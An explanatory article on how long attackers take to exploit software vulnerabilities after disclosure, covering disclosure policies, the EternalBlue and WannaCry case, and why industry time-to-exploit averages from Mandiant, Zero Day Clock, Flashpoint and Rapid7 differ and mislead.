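# Time from software vulnerability disclosure to working exploit

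## How a software vulnerability passes from discovery to attack

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a computer over the internet. Any sufficiently complicated program contains some. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone finds it, and until then it does no harm. Once it is found, the program's maintainers can write a fix, the people who run the program can install it, and an attacker can build a tool that exploits the flaw on every machine that lacks the fix. Security firms track the number of days between a vulnerability becoming public and the first attack on it. That number depends on when different people do each of several pieces of work.

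### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Windows computers share files over a network through a protocol called Server Message Block (SMB). Until March 2017, the server side of SMB's first version mishandled certain messages. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), an attacker could run code on the receiving computer by sending it specially crafted messages. This flaw is a vulnerability, and a program that builds and sends such messages to take control of the computer is an exploit. Attackers often need to exploit several vulnerabilities in sequence, because modern systems have more than one barrier between an outsider and full control. Security researchers call such a sequence an exploit chain.

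A proof of concept is published code that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. Turning it into a usable attack may take much more work. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software from Google and other companies, argues that attackers could use almost none of its proofs of concept without substantial further work. One reason is that the team typically publishes only one part of the chain of exploits an attack would need. The first public exploit code and the first attack can therefore be weeks or years apart.

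A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Releasing a patch and installing it are also separate events, often handled by different organisations. A chip maker may fix its driver and pass the fix to a phone maker, which has to build it into its own update. The phone's owner then has to download that update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, points out that the owner is no safer until that last step.

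Most of the public dates come from two kinds of record. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry that gives a vulnerability its standard identifier and a publication date; the SMB flaw is CVE-2017-0144. A KEV (known exploited vulnerabilities) catalogue lists the far smaller number that attackers have used. The best known belongs to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) used a database that, in early November 2026, held 418,263 CVE records and 1,766 entries from CISA's catalogue, equal to less than half a percent of the CVE records. A catalogue's maintainers add a vulnerability only after someone has noticed an attack, so the first attack happened no later than the listing date and may have happened much earlier.

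### The dates in a vulnerability's life

In the order that defenders would like, a vulnerability's life runs as follows:

1. **Introduced.** A programmer writes the flawed code and the maintainer ships it.
2. **Discovered.** Someone notices the flaw.
3. **Reported.** The finder tells the maintainer.
4. **Patched.** The maintainer releases a fix.
5. **Disclosed.** The vulnerability becomes public, usually through an advisory or a CVE record.
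6. **First public exploit code.** Someone publishes a proof of concept or a working exploit.
7. **First attack.** Someone uses the vulnerability against a real target.
8. **Patch installed.** This date differs for every machine.

Real cases often depart from this sequence. If the finder is an attacker, there may be no report, and the first attack can come years before the patch. Patch and disclosure frequently fall on the same day. Project Zero treats them as nearly the same for open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code and a capable reader can work backwards to the flaw, even if the maintainer never labels the change as a security fix. The first and last dates on the list are rarely public, since CVE records give the affected versions but not when the flaw was introduced, and each organisation keeps its own installation dates.

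Analysts measure the time between pairs of these dates. Five of the intervals matter most for the race between attack and repair.

| Interval | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | Report to the maintainer | Patch release |
| Disclosure to public exploit | Disclosure | First public exploit code |
| Time to exploit | Disclosure or patch release | First known attack |
| Exploitation to patch | First known attack | Patch release |
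| Patch gap | Patch release | Installation on a given machine |

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the last of these the "patch gap". Time to exploit is the one that is defined inconsistently. Some analysts measure it from disclosure and others from the patch, whereas Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measure it from the earliest date on which anyone is on record as knowing of the flaw. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different times to exploit for the same vulnerability.

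The time to exploit can also be negative. If the first attack takes place on the 3rd of a month and the maintainer releases a patch on the 10th, the time to exploit, counted from the patch, is minus seven days. Such a vulnerability is called a zero-day because attackers use it before a patch exists, when the maintainer has had zero days to respond. It is still a zero-day if the flaw is public but unpatched, because users have nothing to install. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and patched but still present on machines whose owners have not updated, with n standing for the days elapsed.

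A flaw can be a zero-day one week and an n-day the next, and the defence changes with it. Prompt updating would stop an n-day attack, but until a patch for a zero-day arrives, defenders have to rely on measures such as blocking the affected service. The attacker's work changes too, because an attacker can study the patch for an n-day.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day deadline

A well-intentioned researcher who finds a vulnerability must decide whom to tell and when. Publishing immediately alerts attackers too, while telling only the maintainer keeps the flaw secret but sets no deadline for fixing it. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, describes the steps. The researcher confirms that the flaw is real, usually by triggering it, and reports it privately. The maintainer confirms the report,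 then writes, tests and releases a patch. The researcher withholds the details for a fixed period, commonly 90 days.

Project Zero adopted a fixed deadline because its researchers were frustrated with letting software vendors choose the disclosure date. They had done so for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. When Google (2015) extended the team's 90-day limit to the rest of the company, Yahoo had the same limit, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, allowed 120 days. By July 2025 Project Zero had applied its deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities, and only 95 of them had become public without a patch. Project Zero also publishes its deadlines. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

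In 2021, Project Zero added a second waiting period to give users time to update. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days to patch it instead of 90.

Project Zero has often had to defend publishing details of unpatched flaws, which can seem reckless. It argues that turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes real skill and money, and that anyone with enough of both could find another way in. This defence holds only if exploits are expensive to write. The 90-day deadline also depends on nobody else finding the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year.

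In November 2026 two organisations that report many vulnerabilities decided that these premises no longer held. Silvanovich announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish a bug's details 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when the patch came out. The period would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra period for updating, arguing that attackers with AI models can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. Users lose the most time to update when a patch comes late. A patch released on day 83 used to give them 30 days to install it before the details appeared, and now gives them seven.

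Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure timeline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company reasoned that models can now help write fixes, and that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

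The two policies differ on how much protection secrecy still provides. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, while Silvanovich thinks such a delay can create a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic also sets its deadline by severity, which Silvanovich rejects because a flaw's severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find it. Both announcements come from people at companies that build these models, who therefore see the problem early, but neither gives a figure for how often rediscovery now happens.

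### EternalBlue and WannaCry, 2017

The SMB flaw shows how far apart the dates can be. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the flaw, wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue, and kept the exploit for its own operations for more than five years. After someone stole the exploit, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch and disclosed the flaw in a public bulletin on the same day, 14 March 2017.

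On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of attack tools for Windows, as CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) records, and EternalBlue was among them. The interval from disclosure to public exploit was 31 days. It reflects only when the group chose to publish, not how long EternalBlue took to write, because the exploit was finished years before the bulletin appeared.

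On the day of the leak, Ullrich (2017) noted in *ETERNALBLUE* that the March patch already covered the flaw. SANS, the security institute Ullrich was writing for, left its public alert level at green.

WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key), began spreading on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines without anyone clicking on anything. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a researcher activated a kill switch that evening. This mass attack came 28 days after the leak made the exploit public and 59 days after the patch was released. The patch gap was therefore at least 59 days for every infected machine that could have had the March update.

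In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). Thirty-four had infected machines. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, in some cases because staff shut systems down as a precaution. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the fix. But NHS Digital could not force trusts to act. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would also have kept the infection out, even where machines were unpatched. The patch had been ready for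 two months, so writing it faster would not have saved any of these machines.

The time to exploit is harder to state. Taking WannaCry as the first attack gives 59 days, but that is certainly too long. From 21 April researchers were reporting tens of thousands of computers with DoublePulsar, a hidden means of access from the same leak, so criminals had started using the leaked tools within about a week. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published more than two years after the patch, traced the use of a sibling flaw, CVE-2017-0143, to an espionage group that attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. Microsoft fixed that flaw in the same bulletin as EternalBlue's, so its time to exploit was minus 348 days. As Ullrich remarked at the time, the bulletin marked every vulnerability in it as unused by attackers, so an analyst working in 2017 would have wrongly classed the sibling flaw as an n-day.

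### The question of lead time

Arguments about advanced AI depend partly on lead time, the time from knowing that something is possible to having it working and in use. A machine that thinks faster shortens lead time roughly in proportion if most of that time is spent thinking, but may make little difference if most of it is spent building factories, running trials or persuading institutions to act. Thinking may matter more in software than in any other field, because an exploit needs no raw materials and its author can often test it on a spare machine in minutes.

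The published figures do not settle which of these intervals have shortened, or how much of the change is due to AI. Industry averages of the time to exploit have dropped from about two months in 2018 to below zero. Much of that drop, which looks like an effect of AI, came before AI models could write exploits. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even in 2026, when the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled.

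## Industry averages of time to exploit since 2018

The best-known average time to exploit comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It fell from about two months in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2025. Three other series, from a website called the Zero Day Clock and the security companies Flashpoint and Rapid7, cover much of the same period and also fall. For 2025, the Zero Day Clock reports 0 days, Rapid7 5 and Flashpoint 44. The analysts used different pairs of dates, sets of vulnerabilities and ways of averaging, which is enough to explain why the four figures differ.

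### Counting from the patch

SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reports Mandiant's mean time to exploit as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Mandiant's mean for 2020–21 was 44 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives means of minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025.

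Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) counted the days from each patch to the first attack reported with a date. The 2023 figure of 5 days is also an average time "before or after a patch", according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement of Mandiant's latest annual report, Kutscher (2026) interprets the figure of minus 7 days to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

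The starting date matters because some flaws become public before a patch is available. In Metrick and colleagues' data, 59% of the patches came out on the day of disclosure, but the average wait was about nine days. One Windows flaw went public in December 2018 and had no patch until May 2019. Counting from disclosure instead of the patch would have made the average time to exploit about nine days longer. If the gap was still nine days in 2025, Mandiant's average of minus 7 days would become plus 2. So a negative average counted from the patch doesn't show that attackers usually exploit flaws before they are public.

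The average includes zero-days and could not be negative without them. The 2023 study covered 138 vulnerabilities. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary by one of Google's community managers, divides them into 97 zero-days and 41 n-days.

A mean time to exploit that includes both n-days and zero-days is sensitive to the proportion of each. If attackers always exploit n-days 30 days after the patch and zero-days 10 days before it, the mean is 10 days when there are equal numbers of each. It falls to 2 days when zero-days make up 70% of the set and to minus 2 days at 80%, even though attackers have not become any faster at writing exploits.

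The share of zero-days in Mandiant's data rose from 58% in 2018–19 to 62% in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023, with the last two figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2024). That 12-percentage-point rise can't explain the 58-day drop in the mean by itself unless zero-day attacks come almost 500 days earlier than n-day attacks on average. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's explanation is that attackers were also exploiting n-days sooner after disclosure.

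Mandiant also changed how it chose vulnerabilities. Metrick and colleagues studied 60 that were either first exploited or assigned a CVE number between January 2018 and September 2019. These included two older flaws, numbered in 2010 and 2012, that attackers were first seen using in 2019. The 2023 study included only vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, so it could not include delays of seven or nine years.

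A few such cases can dominate a mean. A nine-year wait adds about 55 days to the average of a set of 60, and the two old flaws together would add roughly 90, more than the entire 63-day figure. If that figure comes from the same 60 vulnerabilities, either Mandiant removed its extreme cases or zero-days with long histories of exploitation offset them. An analyst's decision about a single outlier could change the average by more than the 39 days it fell between 2021–22 and 2025.

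The dates are approximate too. Metrick and colleagues considered their intervals conservative, because the date of a first attack often stays private and some attacks probably went unnoticed. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that the first attack on some of the 2023 vulnerabilities is dated only to the month or quarter. Errors from imprecise dates may partly cancel out over 138 vulnerabilities, but errors from unnoticed attacks don't, because they can only make the recorded first attack too late.

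The average also reflects only the first attacker to use each flaw. For example, the North Korean group APT37 was exploiting CVE-2018-4878, a vulnerability in Adobe's Flash Player, by 3 September 2017, months before it became public. The Russian group APT28 was exploiting it within eight days of disclosure, and financially motivated criminals within about a month. Only APT37's date counts towards the time to exploit, although a typical company had more reason to worry about the criminals.

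The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days. One was CVE-2025-53770, in Microsoft's SharePoint server. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited it as a zero-day and three more did so after the patch. The other two flaws were in SAP and Oracle business software.

The metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) come from investigations of targeted attacks, whose victims probably encounter more zero-days than other computer users. As for the cause of the latest drop, Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

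### Counting from disclosure

The Zero Day Clock starts at disclosure. Sergej Epp, chief information security officer at the security company Sysdig, built it as a live dashboard, which Resilient Cyber welcomed as a picture of "systemic failure". Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* sets out the calculation:

1. Take every vulnerability in CISA's KEV catalogue or in the broader one that the security company VulnCheck maintains. This comes to about 1.5% of all CVE records.
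2. Subtract the CVE record's publication date from the date the catalogues give for exploitation. Where catalogue dates are missing for records from before 2022, use a date from VulnCheck's database of exploit code.
3. Group the results by the year in the CVE number and find each year's median.

The median time to exploit is 771 days for vulnerabilities numbered in 2018. It falls to 231 days for 2020 and 68 for 2021, stays at 68 for 2022, then drops to 5.3 days for 2023, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. The clock also includes a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of values. For 2023 it is 127 days, 24 times the median. Half of that year's vulnerabilities had an exploitation date within about five days of disclosure, but others were exploited much later, which raised the mean. Both figures are correct, but 2023 looks more alarming when only the median is cited.

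The zero for 2025 means that 54% of that year's vulnerabilities had an exploitation date on or before the day of disclosure. Zero Day Clock calls all of these zero-days, but Mandiant would classify some of them as n-days. For example, if a vendor publishes an advisory and a patch in the morning and the first attack comes that afternoon, Mandiant would count the vulnerability as an n-day.

The clock also excludes any vulnerability with an exploitation date more than 180 days before disclosure, on the grounds that such gaps usually come from CVE numbers assigned long afterwards. But some of these gaps are real. An espionage group exploited a flaw related to EternalBlue 348 days before the bulletin, and the clock would exclude a case like that.

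An earlier version of Zero Day Clock's method used the earliest date from any source, including the day someone opened a public repository containing a proof of concept. The project acknowledged that a proof of concept is not a usable weapon, but counted it as the start of exploitation. The resulting measure is closer to the interval from disclosure to public exploit than to the time to exploit. In a blog post also titled *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) complains that the project left its terms for exploit code undefined, and that almost nobody was cataloguing exploited vulnerabilities in 2018. CISA's catalogue opened only in November 2021, which can make attacks on older flaws look later than they were.

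The clock's results have also changed. Resilient Cyber quotes a median of 84 days for 2021, while the guide lists 68. Both figures are based on 3,515 vulnerabilities, so the difference probably comes from the dates.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026) uses the series in *Certifying Ghosts* to argue against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities in their products without delay. Mayoral-Vilches, whose employer Alias Robotics develops AI agents for security work, thinks manufacturers can't fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers can exploit them.

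The paper also cites an exponential curve that fits the medians with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The curve reaches one day by 2028, even though the recorded median for 2024 was already below one day. An exponential decline from 771 days in 2018 to one day in 2028 passes through about seven days in 2025, when the clock recorded a median of zero. The R² is high because the values for 2018 and 2019 are so large that misses of a few days or weeks in later years hardly affect it. The curve therefore describes the early decline fairly well but predicts values near zero poorly.

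Even the share of vulnerabilities attacked by the day of disclosure depends on how an analyst groups them. For 2025, VulnCheck puts it at 29% and the clock at 54%. VulnCheck's percentage is of the 884 vulnerabilities, including older ones, for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, while the clock's is of the 483 numbered in 2025. The two percentages probably cover much the same attacks, divided by different totals, since 29% of 884 is about 256 and 54% of 483 is about 261.

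Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* also measures the time from disclosure to the first observed exploitation. The average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, a drop that Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* puts at 94%. Flashpoint doesn't say how many vulnerabilities it used or how it treats zero-days and outliers, so outsiders can't recompute the averages.

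These averages can be roughly checked against the Zero Day Clock if means are compared with means. Flashpoint's average is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the clock's trimmed mean in every year from 2020 to 2025, and the two decline together. An ordinary mean is normally higher than a trimmed one when a few vulnerabilities are first attacked only after years. Flashpoint's 44 days and the clock's zero for 2025 therefore conflict less than they appear to.

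Flashpoint and Mandiant also report opposite proportions of n-days and zero-days. N-days make up over 80% of the known exploited vulnerabilities Flashpoint tracked over four years, whereas 70% of Mandiant's 2023 set were zero-days. The attackers in the two datasets may behave differently. Criminals who can reuse published exploit code have little reason to pay for a zero-day. Flashpoint cites leaked chat logs in which members of the ransomware group BlackBasta discussed 65 vulnerabilities, 54 of which were already known to have been exploited.

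### Counting to a catalogue listing

Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) also starts counting when the CVE record is published, but stops when CISA adds the vulnerability to its catalogue. It focuses on newly disclosed vulnerabilities with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. The median time to listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The number of these vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146.

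CISA may list a flaw months after the first attack. If spies exploit a flaw for two months before anyone discloses it, and CISA lists it two days after disclosure, it enters Rapid7's series as plus 2 days. Almost no flaw can enter the series as a negative number. The median would also fall if CISA processed reports faster, even if attackers changed nothing. Rapid7 (2026) nevertheless announced the figure under the heading "From disclosure to exploitation in days, not weeks".

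An older Rapid7 series measures the time from disclosure to known exploitation. According to TechTarget, the report for 2022 gave a median of one day, with 56% of the vulnerabilities exploited within a week of disclosure. The report covered only vulnerabilities that Rapid7 had selected. Comparing the one-day median with Rapid7's five-day median for 2025 would suggest that attackers had slowed down.

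### Four values for one year

The table gives each series in days. Mandiant's first three values each cover about two years, and the Zero Day Clock's last row is based on only 44 vulnerabilities counted up to May 2026.

| Year | Mandiant: mean, patch to first attack | Zero Day Clock: median, disclosure to exploitation date | Zero Day Clock: trimmed mean, same dates | Flashpoint: mean, disclosure to first observed attack | Rapid7: median, CVE publication to CISA listing |
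|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 (2018–19) | 771 | 830 | – | – |
| 2019 | 63 (2018–19) | 485 | 613 | – | – |
| 2020 | 44 (2020–21) | 231 | 487 | 745 | – |
| 2021 | 32 (2021–22) | 68 | 304 | 518 | – |
| 2022 | 32 (2021–22) | 68 | 263 | 405 | – |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 127 | 296 | – |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 53 | 115 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 0.0 | 21 | 44 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | – | 0.0 | 2.4 | – | – |

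Time to exploit in 2025 can have four different values even if nobody miscounted. In a hypothetical set of five vulnerabilities, A to E, the vendor discloses each flaw and releases its patch on day 0.

| Vulnerability | First attack | Catalogue listing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Day −70 | Day 1 |
| B | Day −40 | Day 3 |
| C | Day −13 | Day 5 |
| D | Day 2 | Day 9 |
| E | Day 86 | Day 95 |

In this example, the average of all five first attacks is minus 7 days. Leaving out the zero-days means averaging only D and E, which gives 44 days. The median time to listing is 5 days. Raising every negative value to zero before taking the median of the first attacks, as the Zero Day Clock used to do, gives 0. All four results describe the same attacks and the same chances for defenders to stop them. The actual data are much messier, and Flashpoint may not have excluded zero-days from its average.

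The example also shows that a single average is a poor measure of how quickly exploits are written. If an attacker had begun using A a month earlier, the mean time of the first attacks would have dropped by six days. That could happen without anyone writing the exploit faster, if the attacker found the flaw sooner or investigators later uncovered an older break-in.

All the companies behind these figures sell protection against the attacks they count. That gives them a reason to lead with the most dramatic statistic, but it doesn't make their dates wrong, and they see attacks that few others do. Flashpoint's post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration, and Rapid7's briefing ends with a free trial. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), president of security products at Google Cloud, wrote that the window between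 disclosure and exploitation had "already largely vanished". The same post lists many of the company's security products. His claim fits Mandiant's average and the Zero Day Clock's median, but Flashpoint's average for 2025 was still six weeks.

Mandiant's minus 7 is the least useful number in the table for deciding how quickly to install patches, because no organisation could patch fast enough to beat it. The time attackers take to exploit n-days is more relevant, and its spread matters more than its average. ReliaQuest, another security company, studied only n-days in the middle of 2023 and found an average of 24.5 days from disclosure to exploitation. Attackers had exploited 41% of them within a week and 55% within two weeks. An organisation that installed every patch two weeks after disclosure would have been too late for more than half of these flaws, although the average suggests it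 had ten days to spare.

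## What the dates in public records can and cannot show

Mandiant, the Zero Day Clock, Flashpoint and Rapid7 all start from vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. An average built this way can fall even if attackers work no faster. It covers only the flaws attackers chose to exploit, and it leaves out late attacks on recent flaws, which haven't happened yet. The recorded date is often the day someone listed the attack, which may be long after it began. The average also combines n-days with zero-days, which count as negative numbers. Correcting for these effects removes much of the apparent fall since 2022. For earlier years, the public catalogues can't show how large the fall was.

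### The flaws that attackers ignore

Time to exploit can be measured only for vulnerabilities that someone has exploited, and attackers ignore nearly all vulnerabilities. Even public exploit code is rare. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covered 75,807 vulnerabilities over a six-year period and found public exploit code for 3,164, or about one in 24. For those, the median time to publication of the code was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits appeared much later.

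These figures predate AI models that can write exploits. Half of the public exploits appeared within two days, so writing them faster could have saved at most two days each. Most of the time that could be saved was in the slow cases that pull up the mean. However, the study measured when people published code, and an attacker may use an exploit without publishing it.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited with the number of CVE records published in the same period. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because the number of CVE records grew much faster than the number of known attacks. It may rise again, since attacks often come months or years after disclosure. A median time to exploit of zero describes only the one or two flaws in a hundred that attackers are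 known to use, so an administrator can't use it to tell whether anyone will attack a particular new vulnerability.

The set of known attacks also depends on who looks for them. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 to three companies, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning CVE numbers in bulk to flaws in plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. In the first half of 2026, Patchstack was the first to report attacks on 70 of VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws, and CISA was the first for 19. If attackers typically exploit plugin flaws faster or slower than Windows flaws, adding plugin flaws to the list changes the average time to exploitation even if attackers' behavior stays the same.

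### Late attacks that have not happened yet

If a vendor disclosed a flaw in mid-2018 and attackers first used it at the start of 2024, it counts as about 2,000 days in the average for flaws disclosed in 2018. In early December 2026, a flaw disclosed that July can't count as even 160 days, because that many days haven't passed. If attackers first use it in 2032, it will raise the 2026 average then, but until then it is missing from the data, which statisticians call truncation.

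The effect is large enough to matter for the Zero Day Clock, whose median for 2018 is 771 days. By the middle of 2026, no flaw disclosed in 2025 was more than about 550 days old. The 2025 median therefore had to be lower than the 2018 median, even if attackers had become no faster.

Truncation can make a recent average negative when the data include zero-days, even if attackers' behaviour has not changed. StackHawk (2026), a security company, accepts that truncation lowers recent values but argues that it can only pull them towards zero, so a negative average must mean that most attacks have moved ahead of disclosure. Suppose, however, that out of every year's flaws, attackers use six 10 days before disclosure and four more three years after it. Once all ten attacks have happened, the mean for that year is 432 days. While the year is still recent, only the six early attacks are on record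 and the mean is minus 10 days. An analyst comparing an old year with a recent one would see a steep fall, although attackers behaved identically in both. StackHawk also stresses that the clock's mean leaves out the most extreme values, but removing 5% from each end would not prevent this fall, because the late attacks make up 40% of the total in the example.

Late record-keeping makes exploitation in the oldest years look slower than it was, whereas truncation makes it look faster in recent years. Jericho points out that VulnCheck was founded only in 2021. CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November of that year with 287 vulnerabilities. Any of these disclosed in 2018 has an interval of more than 1,000 days from disclosure to listing, even if attackers used it within a week.

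Analysts can avoid part of the problem if they group vulnerabilities by the year of the attack. The code behind VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* does something close to this, grouping them by the year the company listed them. A 2018 flaw that VulnCheck lists in 2024 then counts towards 2024, so recent years aren't missing their slow cases. But the median then depends on the age of the flaws available to attackers. If the number of new vulnerabilities jumps, a larger share of the available flaws will be young, and the median will fall even if attackers pick targets at random.

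Garrity reports that the median time from CVE publication to VulnCheck's listing fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and concludes that exploitation is getting faster. But the drop may reflect growth in the number of CVE records, which rose by 45% over the previous six months. With more new flaws to attack, the attacked flaws would be expected to be younger even if exploitation were no faster.

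### A listing date is not an attack date

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* gives the most detailed public account of where exploitation dates come from. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gathered every dated statement they could find about 3,758 attacked vulnerabilities. Their sources included CVE records, vendors' advisories, several KEV catalogues and networks of sensors. For each event in a vulnerability's life they kept the earliest date, along with the record it came from. They could date the first known exploitation of 3,756 of the vulnerabilities, mostly from catalogues:

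| Source of the exploitation date | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Catalogue listing | 2,401 |
| First detection by a sensor | 875 |
| Post in a Telegram channel | 343 |
| Report repeating a catalogue listing | 87 |
| Other reports | 50 |

About two thirds of these dates show when somebody listed the vulnerability, an unknown time after the attack. *ThreatLens* (2026), which presents a method for ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, warns against treating a listing as the start of exploitation, because the timing of a listing also depends on when people disclose, report and catalogue the flaw. Even a sensor date doesn't show when exploitation began, because a honeypot, a machine set up to attract attacks, detects only attempts against itself, and only from the day its owner switches it on.

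Some listing dates give almost no information about attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 1,041 of their dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog. They excluded these dates from their intervals because exploitation had often begun years earlier.

Patch dates are even scarcer. Only 590 of the 3,758 vulnerabilities (15.7%) had any dated evidence of a patch. The others may still have been patched, since the CVE format has no field for a fix's release date, and 821 of them link to something labelled as a patch. But for about five in six attacked vulnerabilities, these records don't show whether the attack or the patch came first.

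A first version of the measurement, made on 28 October 2026, used wrong dates that greatly inflated the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure. One of the programs feeding the database collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, and recorded each one as an attack observed on the date the code appeared. These entries accounted for 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected the error, the number of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation fell to 3,574, and the number apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

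The Previdian catalogue contained another error. In 375 entries, the listing time matched the publication time of the CVE record to the second, evidently because the catalogue had copied the publication time into the listing field. Accepting those times would have made 157 vulnerabilities appear to have been exploited before disclosure, most of them by a fraction of a second. Excluding those times reduced the number to 69.

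Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could correct these errors because their database links every date to its source. Outsiders can't check an average such as Flashpoint's for similar mistakes.

Rounding dates to whole days also causes errors. CISA gives the day of a listing but not the time. If a CVE record appears at three in the afternoon and CISA lists the flaw that evening, a program that reads the listing date as midnight will calculate a time to exploit of minus 15 hours. Zero Day Clock acknowledges that same-day listings can produce spurious negative values. Mayoral-Vilches, who relies on the clock's data, also accepts that a median of exactly zero results partly from rounding to whole days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat the order of two same-day events as unknown if either has no recorded time.

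These exclusions left 366 vulnerabilities for which the order of exploitation and patch could be determined. The patch evidence came first for 307 and the exploitation evidence for 59. For those 59, the patch followed by a median of 7.6 days. That figure only approximates the time attackers had before a fix existed. For 50 of the 59, the exploitation date is the date of a catalogue listing, which comes after exploitation has begun, so the interval is too short. Many of the patch dates come from Red Hat, which distributes Linux and often packages a fix some time after the original developers release it, and that makes the interval too long. The two errors could cancel out, or either could be larger.

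### Zero-days and n-days in one average

The mean time from patch to exploitation falls when zero-days make up more of the set, as with Mandiant's figures, even if nobody writes exploits faster. For example, if attackers exploit five zero-days 20 days before the patch and five n-days 30 days after it, the mean is 5 days after the patch. With seven zero-days and three n-days at the same intervals, the mean is 5 days before the patch.

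Using the median doesn't solve this. The median of the first set is also plus 5 days, halfway between minus 20 and plus 30, but the median of the second is minus 20, so the median falls by 25 days while the mean falls by 10. A few extreme values have little effect on a median, but here the proportions of two large groups changed.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore treat positive and negative intervals separately. In their data, evidence of exploitation followed disclosure for 2,389 vulnerabilities, by a median of 298 days, and preceded it for 69, by a median of 4.3 days. A single average would hide both the long delay in the larger group and the existence of the smaller one. The intervals behind the 298-day median mostly measure the time until a vulnerability was listed as exploited, and they include attacks on very old flaws, so the median doesn't show how quickly attackers could have moved.

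StackHawk cites figures from Google's threat intelligence team that cover only n-days. Attackers exploited 12% of the n-days in the data within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Greater use of zero-days would not change these percentages, but they still leave out every flaw that nobody attacked.

### Giving every vulnerability the same 90 days

A simple remedy for truncation is to follow every vulnerability for the same length of time. Lbath and colleagues did this with CISA's catalogue. They measured the time from the CVE record to the listing and included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. They also left out records with less than 104 days of follow-up, so the newest records in the study date from mid-July 2026. Flaws from 2022 and 2026 therefore had the same 90 days to enter the count, and an attack six years later did not affect it.

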